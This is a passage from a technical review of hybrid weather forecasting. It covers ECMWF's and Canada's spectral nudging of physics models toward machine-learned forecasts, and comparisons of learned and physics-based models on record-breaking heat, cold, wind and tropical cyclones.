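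Husain and colleagues found that the relaxation time could be too short or too long. GraphCast produces a forecast only every six hours, so GEM has to interpolate between forecasts. A relaxation time of less than six hours would pull GEM toward the errors of that interpolation. At six hours, faults still appeared over mountains, where the two models are inconsistent. Above 24 hours, the forecast blurred because it mixed two forecasts that no longer agreed on where the weather systems were. Husain and colleagues chose 12 hours, and ECMWF's tests confirmed that choice.

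ECMWF also starts the pull gradually. Just after the start, the free-running IFS matches ECMWF's analysis better than the nudged one does. The factor

$$f(t)=\tfrac12\left[\tanh\left(\frac{t}{2.4\ \text{h}}-1\right)+1\right]$$

begins at 0.12, passes 0.5 after 2.4 hours and 0.95 after six, and is practically 1 by 12 hours.

### Which scales and variables to steer

The IFS already represents wind and temperature as spherical harmonics, so choosing which scales to nudge is easy. ECMWF nudges wavenumbers 0 to 20, which correspond to wavelengths above about 2,000 km and account for 441 of the about 1.6 million coefficients on each level.

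The deterministic AIFS, trained on squared error, begins to lose energy at about this scale, so nudging smaller features in the IFS towards it would blur them too. When nudging is limited to larger scales, the IFS has almost the same energy spectrum at day ten as when it runs freely.

The Canadian nudging tapers from full strength at scales above 2,750 km to none below 2,250 km. The nudged GEM still had some of GraphCast's blur. Near day ten, its features between 2,000 and 4,000 km were about 10% too weak. Husain and colleagues could prevent this by restricting the nudging to larger scales as the forecast went on, but this lost much of the gain in accuracy.

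The choice of variables is partly technical. According to Polichtchouk (2026), in *Hybrid Physics Based*, a set of training slides, the IFS allows spectral nudging of only four predicted quantities: surface pressure, virtual temperature, vorticity and divergence. ECMWF nudges the middle two. Virtual temperature is temperature adjusted for water vapour, which makes air lighter:

$$T_v=T(1+0.61q)$$

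where $q$ is the fraction of the air's mass that is vapour. Vorticity measures how fast the wind rotates. Outside the tropics, the balances between wind, pressure and temperature mean that these two determine most of the large-scale flow.

Husain and colleagues do not nudge humidity. When they tried it in GEM, average humidity near the ground improved, but the intensity of tropical cyclones became less accurate. They expect better results with a learned model whose average humidity matches that of Canada's own analyses.

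### A false tide

Nudging divergence, which measures how much the wind spreads out, caused a stranger problem involving an atmospheric tide. The Sun's heating creates this tide, which has two crests on opposite sides of the Earth. The crests follow the Sun westwards, so each place gets one every 12 hours. The AIFS produces a forecast every six hours, which gives exactly two per tidal cycle.

At a longitude where the crests pass at midnight and noon UTC, the six-hourly values of a tide of strength 1 are +1, −1, +1 and −1. Linear interpolation between these values approximates the tide fairly well. But 45° of longitude away, the tide passes through zero at every output time, so interpolation gives no tide. The tide in the interpolated forecast therefore stays in place, strong at some longitudes and absent at others.

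When ECMWF nudged the IFS towards the AIFS forecast, tropical forecasts of pressure and height got worse in a pattern with two peaks around the globe. In *Hybrid forecasting*, Polichtchouk, Clare and colleagues traced the problem to the AIFS's six-hourly output and fixed it by leaving divergence out of the nudging. Nudging all of the divergence except the wave with two peaks brought no further benefit. Hourly AIFS output might remove the cause of the problem.

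### Stopping at the tropopause

Learned models are weaker in the stratosphere than lower down. Husain and colleagues think GraphCast is probably weaker there because its training loss gives the thin upper air little weight. The AIFS also performs less well there, so ECMWF nudges only below the tropopause, the boundary between the troposphere and the stratosphere.

The IFS numbers its 137 levels from the top down. If the tropopause is at level $k_{\text{trp}}$, the strength at level $k$ is

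$$g(k)=\frac{1}{1+\exp(k_{\text{trp}}+5-k)}$$

The pull is below 1% of its full strength at the tropopause, reaches half strength five levels below it, and exceeds 99% ten levels below it.

The model has to find the tropopause at every step and location, which accounts for most of the extra computation. A fixed limit would require less computation, but the tropopause lies near 100 hPa in the tropics and 300 hPa in the polar regions. The limit would have to be at about 300 hPa everywhere to protect the polar stratosphere, so the tropical upper troposphere, where nudging helps most, would not be nudged.

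Forecasts of the lower stratosphere improved anyway, probably because forecasts of the air beneath it were more accurate. Only the forecast height of the 50 hPa surface got worse, because a small shift in its average increased the error.

### Matching the vertical levels

Learned forecasters commonly predict the atmosphere at 13 pressure levels, far fewer than a physics model has. Husain and colleagues interpolated GraphCast's forecasts to GEM's levels and nudged GEM toward them only between 850 and 250 hPa. Nearer the ground, 13 levels give too little detail. GraphCast was also trained on data whose surface conditions and average humidity differ from GEM's, and GEM's cloud and turbulence formulas might have responded badly to those differences.

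ECMWF compared three ways of supplying the missing levels.

| Steering forecast | Nudging reaches down to | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Standard AIFS, interpolated at every step | about 850 hPa | Less accurate in the first three days, and worse in areas of low tropical cloud |
| Standard AIFS, with a second network to fill in levels | about 900 hPa | No harm in low-cloud areas, but smaller gains near the surface |
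| AIFS trained on all 137 levels | the ground | Largest short-range gains, especially near the surface |

Low cloud is a problem because stratocumulus sits beneath a thin layer in which temperature rises sharply with height, and interpolating between widely spaced levels spreads that rise over too deep a layer.

ECMWF adopted the third method. Since nudging uses only wavelengths above 2,000 km, the special AIFS could use a coarse grid of about 120 km, so training it took less compute than training the standard model, despite the extra levels. Its developers trained it on chains of steps up to 36 hours long. When they used 72 hours, as for the standard AIFS, its forecasts lost too much energy even at the wavelengths used for nudging.

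### What 644 forecasts gained

Polichtchouk and colleagues ran 644 ten-day forecasts with and without nudging, with start dates from June 2024 to February 2026. They express the improvement as extra lead time. A gain of 12 hours means that the nudged forecast for day five and a half is as good as the forecast without nudging for day five. The nudged IFS gained up to 1.5 days in the tropics and up to 12–18 hours elsewhere, where the largest gains were in the summer hemisphere.

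Near the ground, RMSE fell by up to 8% against ECMWF's analysis and typically by 3–5% against weather station observations. The station figures are more reliable because ECMWF trained the steering network to reproduce its own analyses.

Nudging also made very poor forecasts rarer. ECMWF calls a forecast a bust if the anomaly correlation for 500 hPa height over a region is below 40% at day six.

| Region | Busts, IFS | Busts, nudged IFS |
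|---|---|---|
| Europe | 6 | 3 |
| North America | 14 | 9 |
| East Asia | 12 | 5 |

The total number of busts fell from 32 to 17. The European figures are too small to mean much alone, but all three regions improved. Forecasts started on neighbouring days can fail because of the same weather, so the effective sample is smaller than the counts. The standard AIFS had slightly fewer busts than the nudged IFS, though not always on the same dates, because the network that steers the IFS makes different errors.

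Nudging reduced errors in tropical cyclone position by up to about 50 km, equivalent to roughly 12 hours of lead time, because it directly improves the large-scale wind that carries cyclones along. Cyclone strength hardly changed, because it depends on smaller features that the IFS still calculates. The standard AIFS placed cyclones slightly more accurately than the nudged IFS but made them too weak. The nudged IFS kept a realistic relationship between a storm's central pressure and its strongest winds.

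In ECMWF's tests, nudging reduced errors in heavy-rain forecasts by up to 5% over hills and mountains in summer, for days with at least 30 mm at northern-hemisphere stations. Errors rose slightly in winter, but the increase was not statistically significant. In North America, by contrast, Husain and colleagues found that nudging GEM improved winter rain and snow forecasts, mainly by reducing false alarms, but had little effect in summer, when large weather systems control less of the rain. The two results cover different regions and thresholds, and ECMWF warns that its samples of extreme events are small.

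Temperature extremes improved more clearly. ECMWF's errors for heat above 35°C and cold below −10°C fell by up to 9% over flat land.

None of these scores measures conservation, and the nudging term is not a physical process. If the troposphere averaged 0.01°C colder in the IFS than in the AIFS over the whole globe, nudging would add about 2 watts per square metre of heat with no physical source. Nudging doesn't act on surface pressure or humidity, so it adds no air or water directly. In their earlier tests, Polichtchouk and colleagues found that the nudged IFS conserved energy and angular momentum about as well as the operational model, or slightly better. The operational model is a modest standard for energy, since ECMWF's physics-based forecast drifted faster than GraphCast in PhysMetrics.Weather.

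### Where the AIFS stays ahead

Nudging does not transfer all of the learned model's skill. Outside the tropics, the standard AIFS is only marginally ahead of the nudged IFS in the upper air, but in the tropics it is ahead by roughly another day. It is also clearly better for temperature two metres above the ground and for rainfall through most of the ten-day forecast.

A plausible cause of the surface results is that the AIFS learns near-surface temperature directly from analyses, whereas the IFS calculates it from soil, sunlight and turbulence, none of which nudging adjusts. The nudged IFS forecasts 10-metre wind better than the AIFS up to day five, probably helped by its 9 km grid, compared with 28 km for the standard AIFS.

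The tropical lead is harder to explain. Polichtchouk and colleagues attribute it to skill at scales below 2,000 km, where the AIFS does not steer the weather model. Blurring might also contribute, since it lowers RMSE. They did not compare the models at large scales alone.

Husain and colleagues removed features smaller than about 1,000 km from both GEM's and GraphCast's forecasts before comparing them, and GraphCast's advantage over the ordinary GEM shrank by a factor of two to three. With the same filtering, the nudged GEM was as accurate as GraphCast or slightly better almost everywhere. The exception was again the tropics near the ground, where the Canadian system applied no nudging.

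### Steering fifty forecasts at once

Nudging is harder in an ensemble because the members have to stay different from each other. If two members differ by 2°C at large scales and the same learned forecast steers both, nudging alone would reduce the difference to about 0.7°C in 12 hours. The ensemble's spread would soon be far too small to represent the uncertainty in the forecast.

In *Hybrid ensemble forecasting combining physics-based and machine-learning predictions through spectral nudging*, Polichtchouk, Lang and colleagues (2026) gave each of 50 IFS members its own steering forecast from a version of AIFS-ENS, which ECMWF trains on CRPS. Each pair of IFS and AIFS members starts from the same slightly altered state, so the two agree at the start. Running the deterministic AIFS from 50 different starting states would not have been enough, because networks trained on squared error produce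 too little spread even at large scales.

The comparison covered 207 forecasts, each 15 days long, from October 2025 to May 2026. Nudging kept forecasts useful for up to two days longer in the tropics and about half a day longer elsewhere. It improved the CRPS by up to 25% for upper-air temperature and wind in the tropics, but typically by only 1–3% when forecasts were checked against surface weather stations.

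The better scores came mainly from smaller errors. For wind at 500 hPa, the spread also shrank, but less than the errors did. From about day six, the spread matched the size of the errors slightly better than it did in the ordinary ensemble.

Nudging improved cyclone track forecasts by 12–24 hours of lead time between days three and six. AIFS-ENS again had the smallest position errors, but its strongest winds were 23–30 knots too weak, compared with 10–15 knots in the numerical model both with and without nudging.

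Some forecasts got worse. Errors in tropical dew point, a measure of humidity near the ground, rose by about 2% in the first six days. In the winter months, forecasts of tropical temperature in the middle troposphere were less accurate beyond day 12. Forecasts of the 50 hPa height also got worse, as they did in the single forecasts.

AIFS-ENS does not blur its forecasts as the deterministic AIFS does, yet it still beats the nudged ensemble for tropical temperature, so blurring cannot fully explain the AIFS's lead in the tropics.

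Since AIFS-ENS keeps its small-scale energy, it could also steer smaller features. Polichtchouk and colleagues tried this in a coarser version of the IFS. Lowering the cut-off from about 2,000 to 950 km improved upper-air scores by only another 1–2%, and lowering it to about 470 km brought no further improvement. If the tropical lead came mostly from features just below 2,000 km, lowering the cut-off to 950 km should have helped more. However, the steering network had a 120 km grid, and a finer one might provide better guidance at those scales. It is still unknown why a lead in tropical temperature remains.

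### Keeping the steering forecast up to date

The skill of a nudged model depends on the data used to train its steering network. For the forecasts from 2024 to 2026, ECMWF fine-tuned the deterministic steering network on its analyses from 2016 to 2023. It fine-tuned a second version only on those from 2016 to 2020. The version with data up to 2023 improved scores by up to 10% over the other, most in the tropics and the southern hemisphere. Polichtchouk and colleagues cannot tell whether the improvement came from more data or more recent data. The nudged IFS beat the free-running IFS even with the version trained on data up to 2020.

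Changes to the analysis can matter as much as the passage of time. ECMWF had to retune the AIFS for the IFS version introduced in May 2026. In its slides, ECMWF (2026) describes the problem as unexpected, since the new analysis was more accurate than the old one. Chantry, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *Adapting the AIFS for 50r1*, link it to IFS changes such as stronger ocean-atmosphere coupling and a new treatment of sea ice.

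Both ECMWF nudging studies used the previous version of the IFS. An operational system would probably need new steering networks after each version upgrade. But if the steering forecast went wrong, ECMWF could switch nudging off and still have its ordinary physics-based forecast.

Canada's weather service faced a similar mismatch from the start, because GraphCast was trained on ECMWF's data but had to begin its forecasts from Canadian analyses. According to Separovic and colleagues, the service trained its operational steering model, GEML, first on ERA5 data for 1979–2015, then on ECMWF analyses for 2016–2018, and finally on Canadian analyses for 2019–2023.

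### Canada's system in daily use

The original Canadian experiment consisted of 122 ten-day forecasts from the winter and summer of 2022. At day seven, nudging gained eight hours of lead time in the northern summer, a few hours more than that in the northern winter, only three hours in the southern winter, and more than a day in the tropics. ECMWF's papers report a largest Canadian gain of 34 hours.

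Nudging also transferred some of GraphCast's errors to GEM. Over Asia in summer, GraphCast's large-scale forecasts were worse than GEM's, and nudging made GEM less accurate there in the middle and upper troposphere. Nudging did not transfer GraphCast's weak winds. At the windiest 1% of times and places in North America, GraphCast's wind speeds were about 3 m/s too low, while the nudged GEM's stayed close to those of the original GEM.

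The system, called GDPS-SN, ran experimentally from March 2025 and became operational on 26 May 2026, although the French half of the Meteorological Service of Canada's confirmation gives 25 May. The service had first expected to launch it in April. Its data distribution team, MSC Open Data, later set the date at 20 May. MSC Open Data (2026) then moved the launch to 26 May to combine it with other changes.

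The published gains are less consistent. According to Environment and Climate Change Canada's news release *Canada to launch hybrid AI weather model* (2026), a six-day forecast would become as accurate as a five-day forecast was before, and forecasters would see major weather systems coming between eight and more than 24 hours earlier. In its technical notice, the Meteorological Service of Canada promised a gain of about half a day at day seven, which is closer to what Husain and colleagues measured in the northern hemisphere. The news release does not specify the region or score used to calculate its full-day gain.

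Canada called its system the first of its kind in the world, and no other weather service appears to have put one into operation by early December 2026. ECMWF's May upgrade introduced new versions of the IFS and the AIFS as separate systems. Its presentations list the hybrid approach as one of three strands of machine-learning work.

Other groups are testing this method. Su, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *An Online Spectral Nudging-Based Correction System*, nudge China's global physics model, CMA-GFS, towards forecasts from FuXi. At Météo-France, Chabot, Bouyssel and colleagues are steering ARPEGE, a global model whose grid spacing narrows to 5 km over Europe. ECMWF is sharing its experience with the Met Office. Canada's weather service has planned to replace nudging with PARADIS, a purely learned model, and may be the first to make such a change.

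## Testing forecasts of weather beyond the record

A physics solver uses the same equations even when a place is hotter or windier than ever before, whereas a learned forecaster relies on its training archive. If a learned forecaster fails whenever the weather goes beyond that archive, that is a strong reason to add physics. Researchers have tested this by deleting strong storms from the training data and by scoring forecasts of weather that broke local records after training ended. Most of these tests compare purely learned networks with physics-based models, so they can show whether forecasting extremes requires physics, but not which way of adding it works best.

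### Training without strong hurricanes

A gray swan is an event that is physically possible but so rare that the training data contain no example. Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?*, created gray swans artificially. They retrained FourCastNet, an early learned forecaster, on ERA5 data from 1979 to 2015 after deleting the dates with tropical cyclones of Category 3 to 5, which have sustained winds of about 50 m/s or more. They deleted these storms everywhere for some versions, and only in the North Atlantic or only in the western Pacific for others. They then forecast Category 5 storms from 2018 to 2023, starting some forecasts when the storms were weak and others once they were strong.

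All versions forecast global weather about equally well, so ordinary scores did not reveal how differently they would perform on Category 5 storms. The version trained without strong cyclones anywhere could not forecast those storms accurately. The versions trained without strong cyclones in only one ocean forecast that ocean's storms better, which Sun and colleagues interpret as learning from strong storms in other regions.

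Sun and colleagues trained 25 networks, including a control version with randomly chosen dates removed, so neither chance variation between training runs nor a smaller archive easily explains the failure. But they tested only one network design, which was deterministic, and did not test whether adding a solver, a penalty or a conservation layer would make up for the missing storms.

*Generated storm lifecycles fill the rare-event tail of short rainfall records* (2026) reports a more hopeful result for StormGen, a network that generates rainstorms. Its developers withheld 96 periods of extreme rain from training, including Hurricane Harvey. They then used StormGen to generate 32 versions of each withheld storm from its initial rainfall, and the generated storms reached the intensities excluded from training. However, the developers had told the network to produce an extreme storm. The test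 therefore shows that a network can generate rain heavier than any in its training data, but not that it can predict when such rain will fall.

### Dubai's rain and storms from elsewhere

On 16 April 2024 a storm flooded Dubai. Magnusson, Hewson and Chevallier report in *Unprecedented rainfall in the United Arab Emirates* that the city's airport received 144 mm of rain, about a year and a half's worth, and the country's wettest station received 259.5 mm, apparently a national record. The storm was a naturally occurring gray swan for networks trained on earlier data, because its rainfall was about twice the highest in the training data for that region.

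In *Predicting Beyond Training Data via Extrapolation versus Translocation*, Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025) examined how GraphCast, FuXi and ECMWF's AIFS forecast the storm. GraphCast and the AIFS predicted the extreme rain up to eight days ahead, while FuXi predicted too little rain.

A network could do this in two ways. It could extrapolate, learning from weaker storms over Arabia how rainfall increases with moisture and rising air, and extending that relationship beyond the strongest of them. Or it could learn from storms at least as strong in other parts of the world and apply what it learned to Dubai, which Sun and colleagues call translocation. They found evidence of translocation but not of extrapolation.

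The review *Comparing Data-Driven and Numerical Weather Prediction Forecasts of Extreme Weather* (2026) concludes that an event that breaks a local record may not be unprecedented for a global model. It also concludes that translocation, in which a model applies what it learned from events in one region to another, may work when the archive contains a good match from elsewhere. For example, suppose the highest daily rainfall in the training data is 70 mm for Dubai and 300 mm for the whole world. A forecast of 140 mm for Dubai would then be twice the local record but less than half the global one.

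The hurricane experiment fits this account. The training data still contained similar storms in other oceans when strong storms were removed from only one, but not when they were removed everywhere. Translocation should also be easier for a network that applies the same weights across the globe, a plausible benefit of spherical structure. But the original FourCastNet lacks that symmetry and still transferred some of what it had learned between oceans.

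### Records for heat, cold and wind

Single storms are weak evidence of how models perform in general. In April 2026 Zhongwei Zhang, Erich Fischer and colleagues published *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*, a global comparison. According to *Beyond the record* (Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues, 2026), the comparison took each place's heat, cold and wind records from ERA5 data for 1979–2017, then checked how well models forecast later events that broke them. GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and FuXi predicted too few new records and made them too mild, and their errors were larger when events broke records by more. ECMWF's physics-based HRES did better. Zhang and Fischer's team concluded that the learned models have a structural limit on extrapolation.

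By October 2026, several groups had argued that the April comparison did not establish such a limit. Part of their argument is statistical. Write the departure of the weather from normal as

$$Z=P+U$$

where $P$ is the part that a perfect forecaster could predict from today's weather and $U$ is the part that nobody could. A network trained on squared error aims at the average outcome, so its ideal forecast is $P$. If the two parts are independent and normally distributed around zero, the average forecast on occasions when the weather turned out to be $z$ is

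$$\mathbb{E}[P\mid Z=z]=\frac{\mathrm{Var}(P)}{\mathrm{Var}(P)+\mathrm{Var}(U)}\,z$$

If the predictable and unpredictable parts of the weather have equal variances, a perfect forecast averages half the observed extreme. It averages 2 units on days when the extreme was 4, and 3 units on days when it was 6, so the shortfall grows from 2 units to 3 although nothing is wrong with the forecast. This happens because picking the most extreme days also picks days when the unpredictable part happened to be large. The shortfall disappears if we pick days by the forecast instead, because the weather averages 2 units on days when the forecast is 2.

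Van Velthoven and colleagues prove a more general version that does not assume normal distributions. For given forecast information, the shortfall never shrinks as the threshold rises. Real studies pool many places and dates, so their curves need not follow this rule exactly.

The same model explains why such a network forecasts too few records. If the predictable and unpredictable parts each have a variance of 1, the weather exceeds 4 units about once in 430 cases, while the perfect average forecast does so about once in 32,000. A single run of a realistic physics model has its own unpredictable part, so it exceeds 4 units as often as the weather does, though often on the wrong days.

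However, this selection effect does not explain why HRES had smaller errors on the record days. In the example, a realistic single run would also average 2 units when 4 occurred, and its RMSE would be 2.3, compared with 2.1 for the average forecast. HRES must have had some other advantage. It might forecast extremes too often or resemble the data used as the truth, or its physics might really be better at extremes. The later studies offer some evidence on each possibility.

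### Counting false alarms

Biegert, Allen and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Fair Comparisons of AI- and Physics-Based Weather Models for Extreme Events*, asked how much information a forecast contains about extremes, even if the values it predicts are too mild. Suppose a model forecasts 38°C where the record is 40°C. If a third of its past forecasts near 38°C preceded temperatures above 40°C, a forecaster who knows this can issue a useful warning.

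Biegert and colleagues converted every forecast into a probability distribution, using the same statistical method for all models and fitting it separately at each grid point. They scored the distributions with a version of the CRPS that counts only values beyond the record. The score covers all days, so it also penalises probability given to records that did not happen. In about 700 forecasts from 2020, checked against ERA5, GraphCast beat HRES for every variable, type of record and lead time.

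This measures potential skill, because the method fitted its corrections to the same year it was tested on. In a separate check, Biegert and colleagues fitted the corrections for HRES and Pangu-Weather to 2018–2019 and applied them to 2020. The ranking mostly held for the hottest and coldest 1% of conditions, which are much more common than records. They used a 1.5° grid, which may discard more of the fine detail in HRES than in the smoother learned forecasts.

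Biegert, Zhongwei Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested the explanation directly in a follow-up, *Can We Trust Evaluations of AI Weather Forecasts for Extremes?* They compared HRES with three deterministic learned models at 708 start times in 2022. All four started from ECMWF's operational analyses, which also served as the truth. The table shows how well the models forecast records over land, averaged over lead times of one to ten days. A frequency of 1 means that a model forecast as many records as occurred.

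| Model | Heat: missed | Heat: false alarms | Heat: frequency | Wind: missed | Wind: false alarms | Wind: frequency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HRES | 47% | 65% | 1.52 | 62% | 62% | 0.99 |
| GraphCast | 70% | 50% | 0.60 | 91% | 68% | 0.27 |
| Aurora | 73% | 29% | 0.38 | 90% | 36% | 0.15 |
| Pangu-Weather | 82% | 50% | 0.37 | 96% | 76% | 0.18 |

The false-alarm figures are shares of the records each model forecast. HRES missed the fewest records, but about two in three of its heat-record forecasts were wrong, and it forecast 50% more heat records than occurred. This supports the idea that an excess of extreme forecasts helped it in the April comparison, at least for heat. It forecast about the right number of wind records, so that explanation does not apply to wind.

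The ranking of the models depended on the score. HRES generally performed best when the team scored only days when a record was broken, but it ranked last at longer lead times under a weighted squared error that includes false alarms. The weighted score gives 3 penalty points to a forecast 1°C above the record when the temperature turns out 1°C below it, but only 1 point to the opposite mistake. It therefore suits users who would rather miss a heatwave than receive a false warning, and few emergency planners have that preference.

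On the earlier paper's measure of potential skill, HRES was best at short range, and no model led consistently at longer ranges. The team found that the models contained similar amounts of information about records and differed mainly in how well their forecast values matched the outcomes on average. A simple statistical correction can improve that match without changing the network or adding physics.

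### Learned ensembles and record weather

An ensemble avoids much of this difficulty, because it can give a record a 20% chance while its average stays well below the record. Van Velthoven and colleagues compared four learned ensembles with ECMWF's physics-based ensemble over land in 2022. The learned ensembles were ArchesWeatherGen, U-Cast, WeatherNext 2 (an operational version of Google DeepMind's FGN) and GenCast-mini (a small version of GenCast). They took each month's records from ERA5 data for 1979–2021, which cover all of the models' training years.

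At two days ahead, the learned ensembles improved the record-weighted CRPS by 18–34% for heat and 34–41% for cold. At ten days, the gains were 2–10% for heat and 9–17% for cold. For wind at two days, three of the models improved the score by 16–19%, but GenCast-mini was 29% worse than ECMWF's ensemble.

The team also raised the threshold beyond the record, in steps based on how much a month's extreme usually varies from year to year. If the July record is 40°C and the hottest July temperature typically varies by 1.5°C, two steps beyond the record is 43°C. In two-day forecasts of heat, the learned ensembles' advantage grew to 55–62% at two steps beyond the record. But only 28 cases in the year were that extreme, counting each grid cell at each time, and most of the improvement came from days without a record. ECMWF's ensemble forecast such extreme heat about eight times as often as it occurred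 in ERA5. On the 28 cases, WeatherNext 2 scored 18% worse than ECMWF's ensemble.

The results for cold are stronger evidence that learned models can forecast unprecedented values. In the 203 cases two steps beyond the record, all four learned ensembles had smaller errors than ECMWF in their two-day forecasts. WeatherNext 2's average score on these cases was 0.38°C, compared with 0.74°C for ECMWF. But neighbouring grid cells often belong to the same cold spell, so there were far fewer than 203 independent events.

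The advantage faded for wind. U-Cast and WeatherNext 2 were both about 5% worse than ECMWF's ensemble ten days ahead and two steps beyond the record. Only ArchesWeatherGen stayed ahead of the ensemble at every lead time and every distance beyond the record.

Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models*, examined record heat in 2022 on a finer quarter-degree grid. They used the Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast probability of an event and its outcome, counted as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. On heat records three days ahead, WeatherNext 2 scored 24% better than ECMWF's ensemble, and the operational version of GenCast scored 21% better. Depending on lead time, 39–45% of records were hotter than every member of ECMWF's ensemble, compared with 9–17% for WeatherNext 2. London's temperature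 on 19 July 2022 was higher than in all 50 ECMWF members, even in the forecast made 12 hours earlier.

Wessel and colleagues also corrected ECMWF's ensemble with a simple statistical formula fitted to its forecasts from 2018 and 2019. The corrected ensemble missed only 9–16% of records entirely, as few as the learned models, and its Brier score for records improved by 14%. Much of the physics model's poor performance on record heat therefore comes from biases near the ground and too little spread between ensemble members, rather than an inability to simulate the weather. The learned models still scored better than the corrected ensemble.

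The records in this study are a weaker test of extrapolation than they appear. Wessel and colleagues defined them from data up to 2017, but WeatherNext 2 trained on data up to 2021, so some temperatures that count as records in 2022 could already have occurred at the same place between 2018 and 2021. Van Velthoven and colleagues closed this gap by using records up to 2021 and still found an advantage for heat.

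Turning a deterministic network into an ensemble after training helps less than training an ensemble from the start. Almeida, Fernández-Torres and colleagues (2026), in *On the Predictive Skill of Artificial Intelligence-based Weather Models for Extreme Events*, ran FuXi, GraphCast and SFNO from 50 slightly altered starting states, using four methods to alter them. They studied the 2022 floods in Pakistan and heatwave in China, as well as global extremes. The resulting ensembles, including SFNO's despite its spherical structure, still trailed ECMWF's physics-based ensemble and AIFS-ENS, which was trained as an ensemble.

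### Which data count as the truth

A record in one dataset is often not a record in another. Wessel and colleagues counted 622,799 cases of record heat over land in 2022 in ERA5 and 795,818 in ECMWF's operational analyses, but only 317,268 cases appeared in both. The operational analyses have a finer grid than ERA5 and show more temperature detail over mountains.

Van Velthoven and colleagues measured how much this matters for the deterministic models in the April study. They selected the record-breaking cases in ERA5 for 2020 and calculated the RMSE of two-day forecasts for them, first against ERA5 and then against the operational analyses.

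| Model | Heat, against ERA5 (°C) | Heat, against analyses (°C) | Wind, against ERA5 (m/s) | Wind, against analyses (m/s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HRES | 2.27 | 0.87 | 1.35 | 1.16 |
| GraphCast | 1.42 | 1.40 | 1.59 | 1.51 |
| Pangu-Weather | 1.48 | 1.42 | 1.60 | 1.53 |
| FuXi | 1.42 | 1.49 | 1.50 | 1.43 |

For heat, HRES ranks either best or worst of the four models by a wide margin, depending on the reference data used to score the same forecasts of the same events. According to the June paper by Biegert and colleagues, the April study's main comparison scored HRES against the operational analyses and the learned models against ERA5. HRES also scored best in a second comparison that used the analyses for all models, but for temperature that reference favours HRES.

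For wind, HRES has the smallest error whichever dataset is used as the truth. This is the best remaining evidence that physics helps forecast records, though the result depends on selecting days when a record occurred. On days when both HRES and a learned model forecast a wind record, the learned model was closer to ERA5.

The scores of learned ensembles also depend on the reference data. When Wessel and colleagues checked heat forecasts against ERA5 instead of the analyses, the operational learned models lost much of their advantage, and ECMWF's ensemble had a better Brier score for records three days ahead. A version of GenCast trained only on ERA5 beat ECMWF's ensemble when checked against ERA5 but did poorly against the analyses.

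Weather stations offer a more independent check, although both datasets also use station readings. At 5,778 stations, WeatherNext 2 improved the Brier score for record heat by 10% at 72 hours and 19% at 84 hours. Both learned ensembles entirely missed about half of the station records, compared with 62–63% for ECMWF's ensemble. The advantage for heat is therefore real, but smaller than the comparison with ECMWF's own analyses suggests. Neither study checked wind or cold records against stations.

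### Tropical cyclones in learned ensembles

Cyclones are a harder test than heat because their strongest winds cover a small area. In *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?*, Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues (2026) used learned ensembles to forecast 178 tropical cyclones of at least hurricane strength and compared the forecasts with those from ECMWF's ensemble. For each storm, they measured how much probability each ensemble gave to the places the storm passed through.

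Among the storms from 2021–2023 that could be scored, GenCast did better than ECMWF's ensemble on 68%, and FourCastNet 3 did better on 58%. FourCastNet 3 uses convolutions designed for a sphere, but GenCast did better than it on 62% of storms. However, FourCastNet 3 underestimated the strongest winds less than GenCast did for about the first six days. The two networks also differ in size and training, so the comparison does not isolate the value of those convolutions. In 2025, FGN did better than ECMWF's ensemble on about 90% of 41 storms.

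FGN and GenCast forecast peak winds that were too weak at short and medium range, while the average error in ECMWF's ensemble stayed within 10%. Wind and pressure still varied together realistically in both models' forecasts. The rank correlation between a storm's strongest wind and lowest pressure was −0.83 for FGN and −0.84 for GenCast, compared with −0.88 in ECMWF's analyses. FGN's training loss scores each variable and place separately, so it doesn't directly reward this relationship.

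The weak winds may come from the training data rather than a lack of physics. ERA5 underestimates cyclone winds, and FGN and GenCast produced storms closer to those in ERA5 than to those in the analyses used for their final training. *Operational tropical cyclone forecasting with AI* describes WeatherNext Cyclones, a learned model that was also trained on a dedicated cyclone database. It forecasts cyclone intensity better than HAFS, a specialised physics-based model with a much finer grid. Neither study limited its test to storms stronger than any in the training data, so they do not contradict the result of the hurricane experiment.

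### What each route could add

Learned ensembles can forecast many local records without added physics. The case for adding physics is strongest when an event has no close match anywhere in the archive, as with the Category 5 storms in the deletion experiment.

A conservation layer would probably not have helped there. An atmosphere with a Category 3 storm can hold the same total air, water and energy as one with a Category 5 storm, so correcting the totals need not strengthen the storm. If the training data contain no strong hurricanes, a penalty in the training loss cannot supply the missing examples. A loss that discourages blur could, however, reduce the network's tendency to make familiar storms too weak.

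A solver can calculate how air accelerates into an unusually deep low even if the record contains no low that deep. In NeuralGCM, however, a network trained on past weather calculates the heating that sustains the storm. A nudged physics model relies less on past weather, because conventional formulas calculate the heating and the learned forecast steers only the largest scales. ECMWF's nudged IFS kept cyclones about as strong as the ordinary IFS did, but the tests did not evaluate unprecedented storms separately.

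There is little direct evidence on hybrids. Wessel and colleagues tested NeuralGCM's ensemble in an appendix, using forecasts from 2020 on a 1.5° grid. NeuralGCM does not predict temperature near the ground, so they used temperature at 850 hPa, roughly 1.5 km up, which is easier to forecast. NeuralGCM beat ECMWF's ensemble for most levels of extreme heat, but the difference was not statistically significant for records. It did worse at the shortest lead times because its members were too similar. Wessel and colleagues did not score a purely learned ensemble on the same variable and grid, so their results cannot show whether the solver helped.

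The other result comes from the floods in northern China in July 2023. The review of extreme-weather forecasts cites a 2024 study by Xu and colleagues, who ran the regional physics model WRF with a global forecast supplying the weather at its edges. When that forecast came from the physics-based US model GFS, WRF gave useful predictions up to three days ahead of where more than 400 mm of rain would fall. With Pangu-Weather at the edges, it did so up to 8.5 days ahead. The longer warning came from using Pangu-Weather, but WRF was still needed to produce the rainfall because Pangu-Weather does not forecast rain. The study Xu and colleagues ran covered a single flood and did not compare WRF with a learned model that forecasts rain directly.

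## Testing forecasts under a warmer climate

In a warmer climate, ordinary days change too, so a network trained on past weather may face unfamiliar conditions at every step, not only during a rare event such as a record heatwave. Translocation, or applying what the network learned in one place to another, may help, since a future summer in Paris might resemble a past one in Madrid. But if the warmest tropical seas get warmer, the archive has no similar region for the network to learn from.

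### Raising the temperature of the sea

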